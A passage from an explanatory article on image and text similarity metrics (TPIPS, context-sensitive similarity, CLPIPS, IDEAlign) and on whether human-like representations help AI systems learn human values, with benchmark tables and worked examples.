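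The researchers used an image generator to make about 24,000 triplets of this kind. A language model planned the variations so that different pictures would stand out in different respects, and another model revised the list of aspects after examining the pictures. Five people then chose the odd one out for each aspect of a triplet, or answered "can't tell", which produced about 1.04 million judgments.

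TPIPS is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, an open model that processes pictures and text. Its training uses the same softmax as AligNet, except that each similarity depends on the aspect being compared. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities match the share of people who chose each picture. If four out of five people chose the first picture for pose, the training target for that picture is 0.8.

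The team also tested TPIPS on the pictures from editing, compositing and 3D software mentioned earlier, which came from 17 programs not used in its training. People saw a reference and two outputs, and chose which output was more like the reference in a given respect. The figures are percentages of agreement with people's choices.

| Metric | Odd one out | Output of 17 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 50 |
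| LPIPS | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| DreamSim | 50.5 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4 | 70.7 |
| TPIPS | 64.7 | 79.3 |
| Agreement between people | 67.5 | about 89 |

On the odd-one-out task, TPIPS scores 2.8 points below the human figure and further below the noise ceiling. As with BAPPS, the human figure is the chance that two recorded answers match, and a model that always picked the most common answer would exceed it.

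Most of TPIPS's advantage over DreamSim comes from having the aspect to compare specified in its input. When people chose the odd one out by overall similarity, DreamSim matched their choice 65.1% of the time and TPIPS 66.5%. Some tasks don't require specifying an aspect. On pictures of a scene from a new viewpoint, LPIPS scored 96.9% and TPIPS 96.6%, and LPIPS takes much less compute to run.

TPIPS doesn't always isolate the aspect it is prompted to compare. When researchers prompted it to compare the number of objects, using a picture of two ducks, it scored other pictures of two ducks as more similar than pictures of two objects of another kind. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't fix this, because a version trained on 60% of the data did about as well as one trained on all of it.

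Naming the aspect answers part of Goodman's objection, since a similarity filter's rule can now specify in what respect two pictures must differ. A developer could have the filter compare a character's identity and ignore pose and background. The researchers didn't test such a filter. Their results are about rankings, so they don't show whether one threshold would suit every aspect.

### Similarity in context

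People often infer the relevant aspect from the other items in view, as in Tversky's experiment with Austria. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A standard metric picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. People picked the canoe when a picture of a deer provided the context.

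Their method computes the similarity of pictures i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are embeddings and A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the context picture. This resembles Nosofsky's attention weights, but it can reweight any direction in the embedding space and not just fixed dimensions such as colour. Suppose the embeddings have one dimension for animals and one for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.7, 0.7). Without context, the cart has a similarity of 0.7 to both. If the deer multiplies the animal dimension by 1.5 and the vehicle dimension by 0.5, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.05 and its similarity to the canoe falls to 0.35, so the canoe becomes the odd one out.

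Born and colleagues tested this on three networks, each with and without AligNet training. They first refitted all six versions to the new task without context. Adding context then raised the accuracy of every version by a further eight or nine percentage points. The AligNet version of SigLIP, for example, went from 59.5% to 68.5%. AligNet's fixed map had evidently not captured the effect of context.

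The way the researchers built the test may have helped. In the original experiment, people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers made each triplet from those two and one rejected picture. They counted the rejected picture as the odd one out and used the central picture as the context. People had never judged whether the two chosen pictures resembled each other. A plain metric that picked whichever of the three was least like the central picture might also have done well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

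### Whose judgment should a check follow?

All these metrics learn from many people at once. *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) instead tried to fit LPIPS to the people using it. Twenty participants each tried to reproduce ten target pictures with an image generator. For each target, they rewrote the prompt ten times, then ranked the ten results by similarity to the target. The researchers retrained only LPIPS's weights, penalizing the metric whenever it did not place a higher-ranked picture at least 0.03 closer to the target than a lower-ranked one.

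The rank correlation with participants rose from 0.43 for LPIPS to 0.52 for the new version. If a person ranks four pictures A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them A, D, B, C, the correlation is 0.4. So a small amount of data from the right task can help, but a lot of disagreement remained. Trinh and colleagues note that they have not directly tested whether the new weights carry over to unseen pictures.

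Although the paper calls CLPIPS personalised, it is a single metric fitted to all the participants together. Suppose 60% of users compare pictures by colour and 40% by shape. When the two give different answers, a metric fitted to everyone will learn to follow colour, so it will match the judgments of the 60% and be wrong every time for the rest. Collecting more answers from the same mix of people would only strengthen its reliance on colour.

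A check should follow different people's judgments depending on the rule it enforces. A copyright filter might follow ordinary observers, as some courts do, and a search tool might follow the person searching. The participants in Levels were adults under 51, fluent in English and recruited online. They can reasonably decide whether a lizard is more like a dog or a cactus, but a check for drift in drug instructions should follow people who know how clinicians read them.

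The majority's judgment may also be the wrong standard. If one nurse in five would misread a rewritten dose, the rewrite is dangerous even though most would read it correctly. AligNet and TPIPS learn the share of people who give each answer. A similar metric for text could in principle block a rewrite if it predicts that even a small minority would see a change, but training it would require answers from enough nurses to estimate the size of that minority.

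### Language models as judges of ideas

*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) compares comments by teachers and language models on pupils' work, using experts' judgments as the standard. The comments analysed pupils' reasoning in maths lessons in one task and suggested changes to pupils' essays in the other. Experienced teachers saw three comments on the same work and picked the one that differed most in what it concluded about the pupils' understanding or what it asked the pupil to change.

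The researchers compared 36 automated measures with the experts' choices, using the Hellinger distance. If pᵢ is the share of experts who chose comment i and qᵢ the probability that a measure gives it, then

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The table gives average distances, so lower is better.

| Measure | Maths reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
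| Equal probabilities for all three | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| OpenAI's ada embeddings | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1 asked to pick the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The scoring method is partly responsible for making the embeddings look almost useless here. It turns similarities into probabilities without a temperature. Suppose comments B and C have a cosine of 0.9, and A has a cosine of 0.7 with each. A is the odd one out, but the method gives it a probability of only 1 − 1.4/2.3, or 39%. If every expert chose A, the distance would be 0.61, so a metric could rank every triplet correctly and still barely beat guessing. A softmax with τ = 0.05 would have given A a probability of 96%.

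A test of style gives better evidence against embeddings. Nam and colleagues rewrote two unusual comments in more formal language without changing their content. Similarity scores rose by between 17% and 82% for five embedding models, but changed by no more than 5% for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The sample is very small, but the result fits the earlier evidence that embeddings depend heavily on wording.

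The language models were still unreliable. On maths triplets that experts found easy, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the most common expert answer about 71% of the time. On difficult ones, the figures were 44% and 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The main results don't include how often the experts agreed with one another, so some of this gap may reflect disagreement among experts. Nam and colleagues recommend using such models to sort cases before human review, not to replace it.

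Both models date from 2025. In the more recent TPIPS results, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another. Newer models may do better.

The form of the question also matters. On the teachers' comments, asking language models for a direct similarity score worked less well than asking for the odd one out. The TPIPS paper reports the same for pictures. GPT-5.4's agreement on the output of the 17 programs was 77.9% when it saw all three pictures together and 73.7% when it scored one pair at a time. A filter or drift check usually has only two items, the output and the reference, so published results for triplets may overstate how well a language model would do in such a check. A developer could add a third item, such as a known acceptable rewrite, but the answer would then depend on which item they chose.

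### Do human-like representations help with human values?

Some researchers hope that making AI systems represent the world as people do will also help the systems learn what people value. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a mathematical argument for part of this idea. They define representational alignment as the share of questions of the form "is x closer to y than to z?" on which two learners' representations agree.

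In their model, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering such questions. If the two disagree on a share ε of questions, each answer carries at most

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With perfect agreement, C is 1. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and at ε = 0.3 it needs more than eight times as many. At ε = 0.5 the answers are worthless. Beyond that point they become useful again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, with learning from few examples hardest at medium alignment.

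Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They report that the networks most aligned with those judgments learned new categories from a few examples far better than networks with average alignment. Highly aligned networks also did better on ImageNet-A and on sketches and paintings of familiar objects, even after the researchers corrected for ordinary classification accuracy.

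The results match the theory less closely than they seem to. The theory puts the worst point at 50% agreement, but the experiment looked for it near the average alignment of the networks tested. The comparison also can't show that alignment caused the better learning, because the networks differed in many other ways. AligNet provides stronger evidence of causation because it measured the same networks before and after changing them.

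*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) tests the link with values more directly. Its learning agents use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are, to estimate a new item's score from the scores of familiar ones. Suppose people rate returning a lost wallet at 9 out of 10 and shoplifting at 1, and an agent must estimate the rating for keeping a lost wallet. A metric based on wording might give the two known ratings weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for an estimate of 7.4. A metric that matches people's judgments of similarity might reverse the weights, for an estimate of 2.6.

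In the experiments, the scores were averages of 20 people's ratings on several values, including morality. Agents with more human-like representations generally learned faster, made safer choices while learning and did better on new cases. When they judged how difficult a task was, however, alignment had no significant effect on new cases. In a control experiment, a kernel based on length helped agents learn a score based on length. That kernel was ineffective for human values, so the human kernel's advantage depended on what the agents had to learn.

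These results support the modest claim that a human-like sense of similarity makes human ratings easier to learn. An agent that can predict the ratings may still not act on them. The ratings are also averages, and the paper leaves open whether alignment with one person would help an agent learn that person's values.

Unusual and deliberately optimised inputs are a harder problem. Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe an adversarial example as an object on which a model and a person disagree as much as possible, and they expect highly aligned models to resist such examples. But a metric that agrees with people on average can still disagree badly on some inputs, and an attacker or a generator trained against the metric can search for them. The photographs in ImageNet-A don't test this, because nobody altered them to fool a particular network.

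DreamSim learned from human judgments but still failed almost completely under attack. The robust version of CLIP, which had trained on deliberately altered pictures, mostly withstood attack even though it had not learned from any of the human judgments in NIGHTS.
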